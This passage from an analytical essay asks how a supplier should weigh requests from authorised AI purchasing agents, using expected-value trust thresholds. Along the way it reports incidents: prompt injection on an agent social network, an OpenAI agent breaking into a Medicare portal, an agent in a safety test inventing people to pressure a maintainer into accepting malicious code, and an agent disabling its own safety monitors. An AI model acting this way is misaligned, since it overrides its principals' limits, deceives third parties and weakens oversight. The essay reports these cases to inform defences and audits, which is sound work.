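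But the card networks opened up partly under legal pressure. The US government sued Visa and Mastercard over rules that barred their American member banks from issuing American Express or Discover cards, and a judge struck the rules down in 2001. Maturing rules can make it safe to admit more people, but a network that profits from exclusion may still need outside pressure to admit them. An agent marketplace's safety claims would be more credible if it held its own agents to the same admission tests as everyone else's, gave reasons when it refused one, and let somebody outside the company hear the appeal.

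## Do authorised agents keep to their instructions?

All five views depend on how often an agent with genuine credentials does something its principal doesn't want, and their supporters mostly assume the answer. If this almost never happens, the supplier can check the signature and the limits and start cutting metal. If it happens with one order in ten, a valid signature still leaves the supplier close to the 12% chance of rejection at which it breaks even.

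News reports about "rogue" agents are a poor guide to whether authorised agents keep to their instructions, because they don't separate agents that overstep on their own from cases of theft or trickery. For each case, it is more useful to ask what the relying party would have learned by checking who sent the request.

### Thieves with real tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many of these companies gave Drift a token to connect to Salesforce, a database of customer records. In August 2025, thieves used stolen Drift tokens to copy those records in bulk.

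The copying ran from 8 August to at least 18 August, according to Google's account of the breach, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The thieves then searched the records for passwords and keys to other systems. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, so the number of confirmed thefts may be lower.

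An identity check would have shown nothing wrong, because Salesforce received valid tokens from an application its customers had approved. Larsen and colleagues found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform. The tokens worked for whoever held them. In the earlier formula, P(genuine) was much lower than anybody believed. But the thieves didn't need to mislead Drift's agent, or even run it, so the breach is no evidence that agents disobey their principals.

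Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, still treats it as a warning about agents. Kolhe works for Okta, which sells identity software, and wants companies to share revocations instantly, so that a token withdrawn in one place stops working everywhere. Instant sharing would have done little to prevent the copying. By 20 August, when Salesloft, the company behind Drift, says it detected the problem, the thieves had been at work for twelve days. Salesloft worked with Salesforce to revoke all the tokens that day.

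Faster and fuller warnings might have limited the damage. According to Krebs on Security (2025), Salesloft asked customers in its first notice to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, but gave no sign that anyone had stolen tokens. Kolhe reports that the internet company Cloudflare, whose exposed data included 104 of its own tokens, heard nothing until 23 August. Salesloft also indicated at first that the theft affected only customers who used Drift with Salesforce, but by 28 August Google had found that the thieves had used other Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of accounts.

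Better credentials would probably have helped most. MWE's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a law firm's alert to clients, reports that intruders were inside Salesloft's development platform between March and June. Short-lived tokens, or tokens tied to a private key, would have been useless by August unless the thieves could renew them or had also stolen the key. The breach therefore supports the case for stronger credentials and narrower authority, even though every credential used in it was genuine.

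### Agents redirected by what they read

An email containing planted instructions can change what the buyer's agent does with its credential, much as a user at Tymshare got the compiler to overwrite the billing file. The agent is still the rightful holder of the credential, so the identity check correctly identifies it. How often an agent is misdirected this way depends on how often it encounters planted instructions and how often it follows them, and published figures usually cover only one of these rates.

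Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, gives some idea of how common prompt injection can be. Researchers at Norway's Simula Research Laboratory collected 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments over 72 hours. Their *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026) counts 506 prompt injections, about one for every 45 items. The count doesn't show whether any agent obeyed an injection it read, although the report's summary calls such manipulation "effective".

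A few accounts did much of the harm, and one was responsible for 86% of the manipulative content. In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, Riegler says that the most prolific manipulators "were instructed" to behave this way rather than coming up with it themselves. Those agents were apparently doing what their principals wanted. An identity check might have led to the people who instructed them, which would help with banning them, but it would not have helped an agent that had already read the posts.

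*Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Keane, 2026), a master's student's paper, found a higher rate in a larger sample, with 13,799 injections in 137,014 items, or about 10%. Keane gives 18.85% for an earlier and smaller collection, but the totals in the paper's abstract, 4,209 injections and 47,735 items, work out at under 9%. Estimates this far apart suggest that the rate depends heavily on what a researcher counts as an injection and which days the sample covers. Anybody could send an agent to Moltbook to cause trouble, so the rate there is likely to be far higher than in a manufacturer's inbox.

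Agents have done very badly in some tests of whether they keep to their instructions. The Decoder reported on an early 2026 test of OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents. When OpenClaw ran on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 91% of injection attacks succeeded, and the agent revealed its standing instructions on the first try. It scored 2 out of 100 for security, compared with 39 when it ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.5. This was a single assessment, but Nguyen and Husain also found large differences between models in their simulation.

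Defences can lower the success rate of attacks. In August 2025, Anthropic reported on 123 test attacks against a version of its Claude model that could use a web browser. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without new protections and 11.2% with them. Developers have released newer models since all of these tests, so current rates may well be lower.

Even a low rate can be too high if an attacker keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

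1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

If each attempt has an 11.2% chance of success, an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. At 1% per attempt, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which real ones aren't. A model that resists one trick may resist similar ones, but an attacker can also learn from failures.

The supplier has a different reason to be careful with such rates. An agent could easily be very reliable overall and much less reliable on the requests that thieves care about. Suppose, using invented numbers, that purchasing agents carry out a million tasks, 100 of which involve a planted email about bank details, and that the agents obey ten of those emails. A vendor could truthfully advertise that only one task in 100,000 went wrong. But if the agents also make 990 honest requests to change bank details, then ten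 of the 1,000 requests to change bank details would send money to a thief. With $40,000 at stake each time, the average loss is $400 per request, far more than the cost of a phone call.

### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an agent that OpenAI was running internally was researching medical spending. It tried to get non-public data from a government health body and failed. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) follows the case through documents tabled in parliament. Accounts of the breach mention no thief or planted text.

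OpenAI told the government that the agent had read parts of the portal's internal files and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or credentials. "Our models took actions we did not intend," it said in a statement quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

The agent got in without an account or password, so it faced no identity check. A check would have correctly identified OpenAI, a well-known company, and a description of the task would have sounded harmless. Neither would have given Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, much reason to expect a break-in.

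Identity would have been more useful after the breach, which Services Australia did not detect. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, during a review of past activity, but did not email the agency until 10 September, 83 days after it happened. If the agent had identified itself in the server's records, somebody could have contacted OpenAI in June, provided they noticed the odd activity.

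The case also supports NIST's concession that an agent may look for a way around its limits. Suppose a delegation lets the buyer's agent read the standard price list but not other customers' discounts. If the agent is refused the discounts and looks for another way in, the limit holds only if the supplier's website is secure enough to keep it out.

OpenAI's agents have also used other people's credentials. Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* describes how OpenAI's models reached US Census Bureau data with a developer's credentials that they found online. The data were public, so the harm was slight. But a check of those credentials would have pointed to the developer. The same was true in the Drift breach, but here an agent had picked up the credentials during an ordinary research task.

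### Ten runs out of 122

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, set agents a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks in July 2026 and ran it 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) identifies ten runs in which an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, with 19 such actions in total, aimed at real people and organisations. The report is unusual in giving the total number of runs as well as the number of incidents.

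| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. It invented several people to pressure one of the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no harm from any of the 19 actions, but it warns that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being vigilant.

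A strong identity check would have helped the maintainer by exposing the invented supporters, but it would not have shown whether the code was safe. The project was safe because somebody examined the code and didn't like it. If the agent had used its true identity, the maintainer would have seen a contribution from a British government institute for AI security, which could well have made the code look more trustworthy.

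The 21% figure is not a reliable guide to how purchasing agents will behave. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. The agents' task was to attack something, and in some runs a faulty prompt led them to believe that they could succeed only by going beyond that task. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public messages offering to cooperate, and later agents found and used its accounts. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort.

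But these conditions don't fully explain the overstepping, because in some runs the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI can't yet tell when the agents understood they were dealing with the real world, and its evidence so far is mixed. An agent that thinks it is attacking a simulation has made a different mistake from one that knows it is deceiving a real person, although the maintainer faces the same malicious code in both cases.

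### What the instructions left out

According to OpenAI (2026), AISI's instructions named the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the open internet. AISI says it had not previously been clear that models trained to behave as people intend needed such guidance.

OpenAI describes another test, run by the security company Irregular, in which the agent's instructions described its situation incorrectly. The agent was supposed to attack a fictional target with no internet connection, but the testers had accidentally left the connection open, and the target had the same name as a real website. The agent broke into the real website. It was arguably following its instructions as well as it could, and no credential would have revealed the testers' mistake.

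Purchasing instructions are full of similar gaps. The employee who asked for brackets mentioned the supplier, the price and the delivery time, but she didn't forbid the agent to make up a rival quote or to read another customer's order if the supplier's website exposed it. She could add both rules, but she would probably miss others. An extra rule can even backfire. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that during routine coding work at OpenAI in October, an agent took an order not to send chat messages as permission to switch off security alerts.

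That last case matters because it came from ordinary work, not a test, and OpenAI has no satisfying explanation for it yet. OpenAI does seem to consider this kind of failure serious enough to hold back a product. IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) mentions reports in September that the company had cancelled a model's release after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The Wall Street Journal had identified the model as GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI planned to release to the public in October.

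OpenAI's decision to shelve one of the newest models shows that the problem had not gone away, and that a developer can measure it well enough to act on the result. It also gives some reason to expect released models to behave better than the worst ones in the news, if developers do hold those back. A supplier can't tell how much better, because the decision shows only that the shelved model fell below OpenAI's standard.

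### From incidents to a failure rate

OpenAI has looked harder than most companies for agents that depart from their instructions, at least since July, when its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Its review covers billions of training and test runs and roughly 50 petabytes of data. By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations about unintended activity, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

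The risk can't be estimated as one in ten million by dividing 100 organisations by a billion runs, because the review was unfinished, one run can affect several organisations, and many runs may never have touched an outside system. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that OpenAI was prioritising cases by the type and severity of their effect on outsiders, so the cases it had found weren't a random sample.

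The count could also overstate the problem. OpenAI says a notification doesn't mean there was a security incident, as Huamani and Burke (2026) report in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*. On two websites of the US financial regulator, its models had only read public information. The research lab Transluce found further activity on government sites, including a failed attempt to hack an Education Department site. It could not clearly attribute some of this activity to OpenAI.

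Records of ordinary use have the opposite gap, because successes, such as an agent ordering the right brackets, are rarely reported. Small failures may also go unreported, since a buyer may simply accept a few extra parts. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* quotes OpenAI's admission that the industry has no clear standard for reporting such behaviour in training, testing or deployment. Reid and colleagues add that researchers often disagree on how to measure a single agent's failure rate. They also distinguish capability, whether an agent can succeed at a task, from reliability, whether it succeeds consistently over repeated trials. A supplier cares mainly about reliability, but a model's best results tend to attract more attention.

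The evidence suggests that capable agents sometimes go beyond what their principals want even when no attacker is involved, and that this isn't confined to tests with the safeguards off. It doesn't show that this is common in routine business. Most of the serious cases involved internal or experimental agents with fewer safeguards than public products, and several began when an agent couldn't finish its task in the expected way. A purchasing agent with ordinary safeguards and an easy order is probably much safer, though any estimate of how much would be a guess.

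### Data that would settle it

Much of the missing evidence is already in the logs of companies that use agents every day. An outside auditor could draw a random sample of finished tasks, including those that nobody complained about, and show each one to the person who assigned it. That person would mark any action they hadn't wanted and judge how much harm it could have done. The auditor would also record the model, its safeguards and whether the agent met an obstacle.

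To show with 95% confidence that agents overstep in fewer than one task in 10,000, the auditor would need to check a sample of about 30,000 tasks and find no cases. At five minutes each, this would take 2,500 hours, or a bit over a year of one person's work, which a big software vendor or a group of its customers could afford. Agents may be no worse than the human purchasing clerks suppliers already deal with, and a similar audit of clerks would allow a comparison.

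Random sampling would find few attacks and few tasks that agents lacked permission to finish, so testers would have to create both. They could give agents with their normal safeguards a set of purchasing tasks in a sealed copy of a supplier's systems, including some that were impossible to finish within the agents' permissions. A good agent would stop and report the problem. The testers would count how often agents looked for a way around the limit instead. They would then repeat the tasks with planted emails to simulate attacks, and again with stricter permissions or better monitoring to see which defence lowered the rate. They would need to rerun all the tests when the model changed.

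If agents very rarely broke their instructions in either exercise, suppliers could rely on identity and narrow authority for most requests. If agents behaved well in the random sample but often went around limits when blocked, a supplier could accept routine orders and watch closely after any refusal. The companies that hold the logs shouldn't choose the sample, because they have the most to lose from a bad result.

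## What a trust judgement has to weigh

Nobody yet knows how often an authorised agent asks for something its principal doesn't want, but the supplier still has to answer the buyer's three requests. Bankers have long made decisions like this with little information. *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems* (Coleman, 1982) retells a story about Hambros, a London merchant bank. On a Friday afternoon, a Norwegian shipowner telephoned the bank and asked for £200,000 within half an hour, because a shipyard in Amsterdam would not release his ship without payment. The manager had no contract, but he asked a bank in Amsterdam to pay the yard, and it did so a few minutes later.

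The sociologist James Coleman compared the manager to someone deciding whether to place a bet. The manager knew he could lose £200,000, and he had a rough idea of what he could gain in future business from the shipowner. He was least sure how likely the shipowner was to repay.

For the supplier, let p be the probability that a request is sound, meaning that the buyer wants it and will stand by it. G is what the supplier gains if the request is sound, and L is what it loses if not. Under Coleman's rule, which he repeated in a 1990 book, the supplier should rely on the request when

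p ÷ (1 − p) > L ÷ G, which is the same as p > L ÷ (L + G).

This advice suits a company that neither enjoys nor fears risk, but people often decide differently. In *Trust, risk and betrayal*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) found that people wanted better odds when a stranger could betray them than when chance decided the outcome. In *Trust Versus Rationality*, Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer argue that people trust others partly because they feel they ought to. The supplier's staff could therefore turn down a good bet out of suspicion or accept a bad one out of politeness.

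### One signature, three answers

Suppose the brackets sell for $40,000 and cost $32,000 to make, a better margin than in the earlier example. The supplier gains $8,000 if the order is sound but loses $32,000 if the buyer rejects the brackets, because no other customer wants them.

Changing the refund account is worth perhaps $50 to the supplier, because it keeps the customer happy and the records up to date. If the request comes from a thief, the supplier loses $40,000. Many customers already have the standard price list, so a leak might cost $5 on average, while helping a real buyer is worth $45.

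| Request | Gain if sound | Loss if not | Rely when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard price list | $45 | $5 | 0.1 |
| Order for brackets | $8,000 | $32,000 | 0.8 |
| New account for the refund | $50 | $40,000 | 0.99875 |

If the supplier is 99% confident in each request, it should send the price list, accept the order and refuse to change the account, even though the same agent signed all three requests with the same key. Sending a price list that included the buyer's private discounts would require a higher confidence threshold, because a competitor could do more with it.

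### Changing the bet

The supplier can ask for different terms. A $12,000 deposit that it keeps if the buyer rejects the brackets reduces L to $20,000, so the threshold for the order falls from 0.8 to about 0.71.

A deposit makes no sense for the account change, but a phone call does. If p is 0.99, accepting the request outright is worth, on average,

0.99 × 50 − 0.01 × 40,000 = −$350.50.

Now suppose a call costs $20 of somebody's time, stops 95% of bad requests and lets every honest one through. The average becomes

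0.99 × 50 − 0.01 × 0.05 × 40,000 − 20 = +$9.50.

With these figures, the supplier should call when p is between about 0.985 and 0.9995. Below that range it does better to refuse without calling, and above it the call costs more than it saves. Coleman's general explanation is that information is useful for moving an estimate of p well away from the point where the decision could go either way.

A check can also pay when the order is already worth accepting under the rule. At p = 0.9, the order is worth $4,000 on average. If the supplier spends $100 to have one of the buyer's engineers confirm the drawing, and the check catches 80% of bad orders, the average rises to $6,460.

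The other side may also try to change the numbers. *A perceptional view of the Coleman model of trust* (Gabbay and Leenders, 2002) draws on a year of observations and interviews at a company whose members sold water filters and recruited new sellers. One member described earning about $170,000 a year. Stories like his made G look so large that joining could seem rational even if the stories were unlikely to be true. A dishonest buyer could inflate G in the same way by having its agent mention a $2 million contract next year. The supplier should calculate G from its own margin on the current order.

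### Why p is hard to pin down

The supplier has few comparable cases to learn from, because its customers rarely change banks. To show with 95% confidence that p is above 0.99875, it would need about 2,400 account changes in a row without a bad one. Even controlled tests give rough estimates. Nguyen and Husain ran most of their simulated attacks 75 times under each set of defences. In cases where an added defence should have made no difference, the share of attacks that failed still moved by 10 to 25 percentage points, so they treat swings of that size as noise. An estimate that is off by 10 points is useless for the refund, and the error could matter for the order too.

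The probability also depends on the supplier's own rules, because thieves respond to them. If the supplier stops telephoning about refunds below $1,000 and thieves find out, it will start to receive requests to redirect $900. The p it measured under the old rule will then be too high.

### Agents that fail together

Coleman's rule deals with one request at a time, which can hide a much larger risk. Suppose 50 customers each place an order like the one for brackets, and each order has a 98% chance of being sound. The supplier's expected profit from all 50 orders is $360,000.

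If the orders go wrong independently, the supplier makes an overall loss only when more than ten of them fail, and the chance of that is below one in 100 million. But if all 50 agents run on one model, and one planted email fools either all of them or none, there is a 2% chance that the supplier loses $1.6 million. The average profit is still $360,000, and the rule still favours accepting each order.

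Real agents should fall between these extremes, since customers give the same model different instructions and tools. Tomašev and colleagues warn that relying on too few kinds of agent makes failures more likely to coincide. The wide gaps between models in Nguyen and Husain's tests are consistent with this, but neither paper measures how often agents in real use fail together. One advantage of a shared model is that a supplier warned by one customer's bad order can quickly hold orders from other customers using that model. The supplier still needs a limit on its combined exposure to each model, as well as a threshold for each order.

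### Doubt and ignorance

A supplier might say it is 90% confident in an order because 180 of the 200 similar orders it has seen went well. It might also give a figure of 90% for a new customer's order because that is its usual figure for new customers. Audun Jøsang, a computer scientist, designed subjective logic to distinguish these two situations. *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities* divides an opinion into belief (b), disbelief (d) and uncertainty (u), which always add up to 1. Disbelief comes from evidence against a claim, and uncertainty from a lack of evidence either way.

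Jøsang (2016), in *Reasoning Under Uncertainty with Subjective Logic*, gives formulas for turning a record into an opinion. After r sound orders and s unsound ones,

b = r ÷ (r + s + 2), d = s ÷ (r + s + 2), u = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2).

The expected probability is p = b + a × u. Here a is the base rate, the share of orders the supplier would expect to be sound before seeing any from this agent. The table uses a = 0.9.

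| Comparable orders | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 9 sound, 1 unsound | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.9 |
| 180 sound, 20 unsound | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.9 |

If the supplier only cares about its average result, it should accept all three customers' orders, because 0.9 is above 0.8. A more cautious supplier could prepare for the worst plausible value of p. One simple way is to count only the belief and none of the uncertainty, which would mean accepting the third customer's order and refusing the other two. This is a choice about how careful to be, because Jøsang doesn't regard belief as a strict lower limit on the probability.

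Judging by the average outcome suits a large supplier with thousands of small orders from agents on different models, because good and bad luck roughly cancel out. It is riskier for a workshop that a $32,000 loss could bankrupt, or for requests that thieves target. But a supplier that always prepares for the worst will never take on a new customer without full payment in advance.

The table also suggests a different response to each customer. A small trial order from the new customer would be worth more than its profit, because it would give the supplier some evidence of how reliable that customer is. The customer with ten orders would pass even the cautious test if it paid a deposit of more than $8,000. The supplier already knows that about one in ten of the third customer's orders goes wrong, so another reference won't help much. The supplier should raise the price or ask for a deposit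 instead.

Evidence can also be plentiful and still conflict. *Uncertainty Characteristics of Subjective Opinions* (Jøsang, Cho and Chen, 2018) distinguishes vacuity, a lack of evidence, from dissonance, which comes from conflicting evidence. If 100 of an agent's orders were sound and 100 were not, the supplier should look for a pattern, such as all the bad orders being for custom parts, before it settles on a 50% chance that the next order will be sound.

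### What the supplier could lose

L depends largely on the action, so the supplier can judge it without knowing anything about the agent. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter controls on actions that are hard to undo, and they would also let reversibility determine the response to a failure. Software can automatically reassign a reversible task to another agent, but it should stop immediately or call a person if the task is critical and irreversible. Most of the evidence the supplier needs is in its own files, such as when the metal will be cut and how long its bank has to recall a payment.

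Recourse lowers L if somebody will pay. Coleman distinguished advisers from guarantors. An adviser who recommends the wrong person loses only credibility, but a guarantor loses money, as Hambros would have done if the shipowner had not repaid. A marketplace that checks buyers before admitting them acts as an adviser, so its approval may raise p. If it also promises to pay for rejected orders, it is a guarantor and lowers L as well. The supplier would want to see that promise in the marketplace's rules, and some sign that the marketplace has the money.

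Harm to other people is easy to leave out of a trust judgement, because it may never appear in the supplier's accounts. In one of the attacks that Nguyen and Husain simulated, a single request gathered private data from two offices of the same organisation to build a combined profile. Because the request looked exactly like a legitimate task that needed both offices, their system flagged it for later review instead of blocking it. By the time of that review, the person in the profile would already have lost some privacy. A supplier that holds other customers' drawings has a similar responsibility to those customers. It could add their losses to L, but banning some disclosures outright is simpler and probably safer.

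### Whether the request is sound

Authority is the easiest evidence about p to check. If the delegation doesn't cover the action, the supplier can stop there. Otherwise, the supplier moves on to the other evidence.

The agent's present state matters because good conduct last month may have come from different software. In Nguyen and Husain's tests, the model that the attackers swapped in did its job, so nothing in its behaviour revealed the swap. Tomašev and colleagues want anyone relying on an agent to check its current condition as well as its reputation, including its workload, its budget, how much more text it can take in, and which other agents it has passed work to. Li and Xia would have the supplier start accepting requests again after a break-in only when it has evidence that the buyer has revoked the stolen authority, isolated the affected actions and met whatever recovery conditions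 the two companies agreed.

It is harder for the supplier to establish what the agent has read, because the evidence is usually in the buyer's inbox. Tomašev and colleagues borrow a term from management theory, the "zone of indifference", for the range of instructions that an agent carries out without questioning them. When work passes through a chain of agents, a harmful instruction within that range can reach the last one unchallenged. The supplier can at least treat an unexpected detail, such as a new account number, as a sign that the detail may have come from outside the usual process.

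The supplier can learn something about the buyer's incentives from public information, such as whether the price of steel has fallen since the quote or whether the buyer is short of cash. A buyer that needs brackets from this supplier every month has a reason to behave well, which should count in its favour even if its software is new.

A record is comparable if it covers similar orders placed by the same version of the agent. The supplier should also check that it isn't counting evidence twice. Jøsang warns about recommendations that appear independent but share a hidden source. Suppose two other companies each report six sound orders. If these are twelve different orders, belief is 0.86, enough for the cautious supplier to accept. If both companies are repeating the same six from a marketplace's records, belief is only 0.75, and the supplier should refuse.

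Finally, the supplier has to ask who controls each piece of evidence, and discount whatever the buyer could have written to suit itself. Li and Xia want the supplier to decide for itself which sources and tests it accepts, though they don't require an independent witness for every event. If the buyer withholds a document and sends only its hash, they would record the document as missing, because the supplier can't read the document from its hash.

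### What a refusal costs

Refusing a good order can cost the supplier more than the $8,000 profit included in the rule, because a real customer may also take its future business elsewhere. If there is a 10% chance of losing a customer who would bring in another $80,000 of profit, refusing a sound order costs a further $8,000 on average. Adding this to G lowers the threshold from 0.8 to about 0.67. Future business of this kind made the shipowner's request worth granting.

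The supplier can do more than accept or refuse a request. Li and Xia list holding it, accepting it in a limited form, passing it to someone more senior, and sorting out the records later. Each option has drawbacks, and checking a minor task may take more effort than the task is worth. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest skipping elaborate procedures when a task is short, predictable and unimportant, like most requests for a standard price list.

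### What the proposals cover

Designers of trust systems for agents have focused on some of these factors more than others. *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (King, Ramdhany and Liu, 2026), an individual IETF draft, sets out requirements for identity, delegation, revocation and audit when agents belong to different organisations. It explicitly excludes the safety of a running agent, the alignment of its model and the filtering of what it reads. Li and Xia offer a checklist of twelve concerns, from identity to billing, but say that it doesn't fully define trustworthiness.

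In the table, "partly" means that a proposal names the factor or deals with one side of it. Some of these ratings are debatable.

| Factor | King and colleagues | Nguyen and Husain | Li and Xia | Tomašev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The action and its reversibility | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Authority for the action | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| The agent's present state | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
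| What the agent has read | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| The principal's incentives | No | No | No | Yes |
| Who controls the evidence | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Comparable record | No | No | No | Yes |
| Recourse | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Harm to others | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Cost of refusal | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |

Tomašev and colleagues propose the broadest framework but did not test it. Nguyen and Husain cover less, but they measured how well some of their checks work. All four identify planted text as a danger, yet none gives the supplier a reliable way to find out whether the agent has read any. The supplier also has to provide its own figures for G and L, since no general system can determine how much the supplier would lose on a batch of brackets.

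### Whether invented numbers are any use

Nearly every figure in these calculations is a guess, so a threshold of 0.99875 looks more precise than it is. But somebody who accepts or refuses without calculating is also guessing, and the arithmetic helps to show which guesses matter.

For the refund, the supplier can change one assumption at a time and see when refusing the request becomes better than making the call.

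| Assumption | Value used | Refusing is better if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the request is sound | 99% | Below 98.5% |
| Gain from a sound request | $50 | Below about $40 |
| Loss from a bad request | $40,000 | Above $59,000 |
| Cost of the call | $20 | Above $29.50 |
| Share of bad requests the call stops | 95% | Below 92.6% |

Calling loses its advantage if the call stops 92% of bad requests instead of 95%, and the supplier probably doesn't know which figure is right. It could find out by having somebody pose as the thief and checking whether staff dial the number already on file or one that the thief supplies. That test would be more useful than another certificate from the buyer's agent.

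The case against accepting the account change outright is much stronger. With the other figures unchanged, accepting would beat refusing only if the gain exceeded about $404 or the loss fell below $4,950. The decision to accept the order at p = 0.9 is also fairly secure, because it holds until p drops below 0.8 or the loss rises above $72,000. So the supplier can be quite wrong about several figures and still make the right choice.

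A bigger danger is that people will choose numbers that give the answer they want. A sales manager who wants the order can write down 0.85 as easily as 0.75, and nobody can prove him wrong at the time. The supplier could have someone outside the sales team estimate p before each decision and record the estimates. After a year, it could check whether about nine in ten of the accepted orders rated at 90% turned out to be sound.
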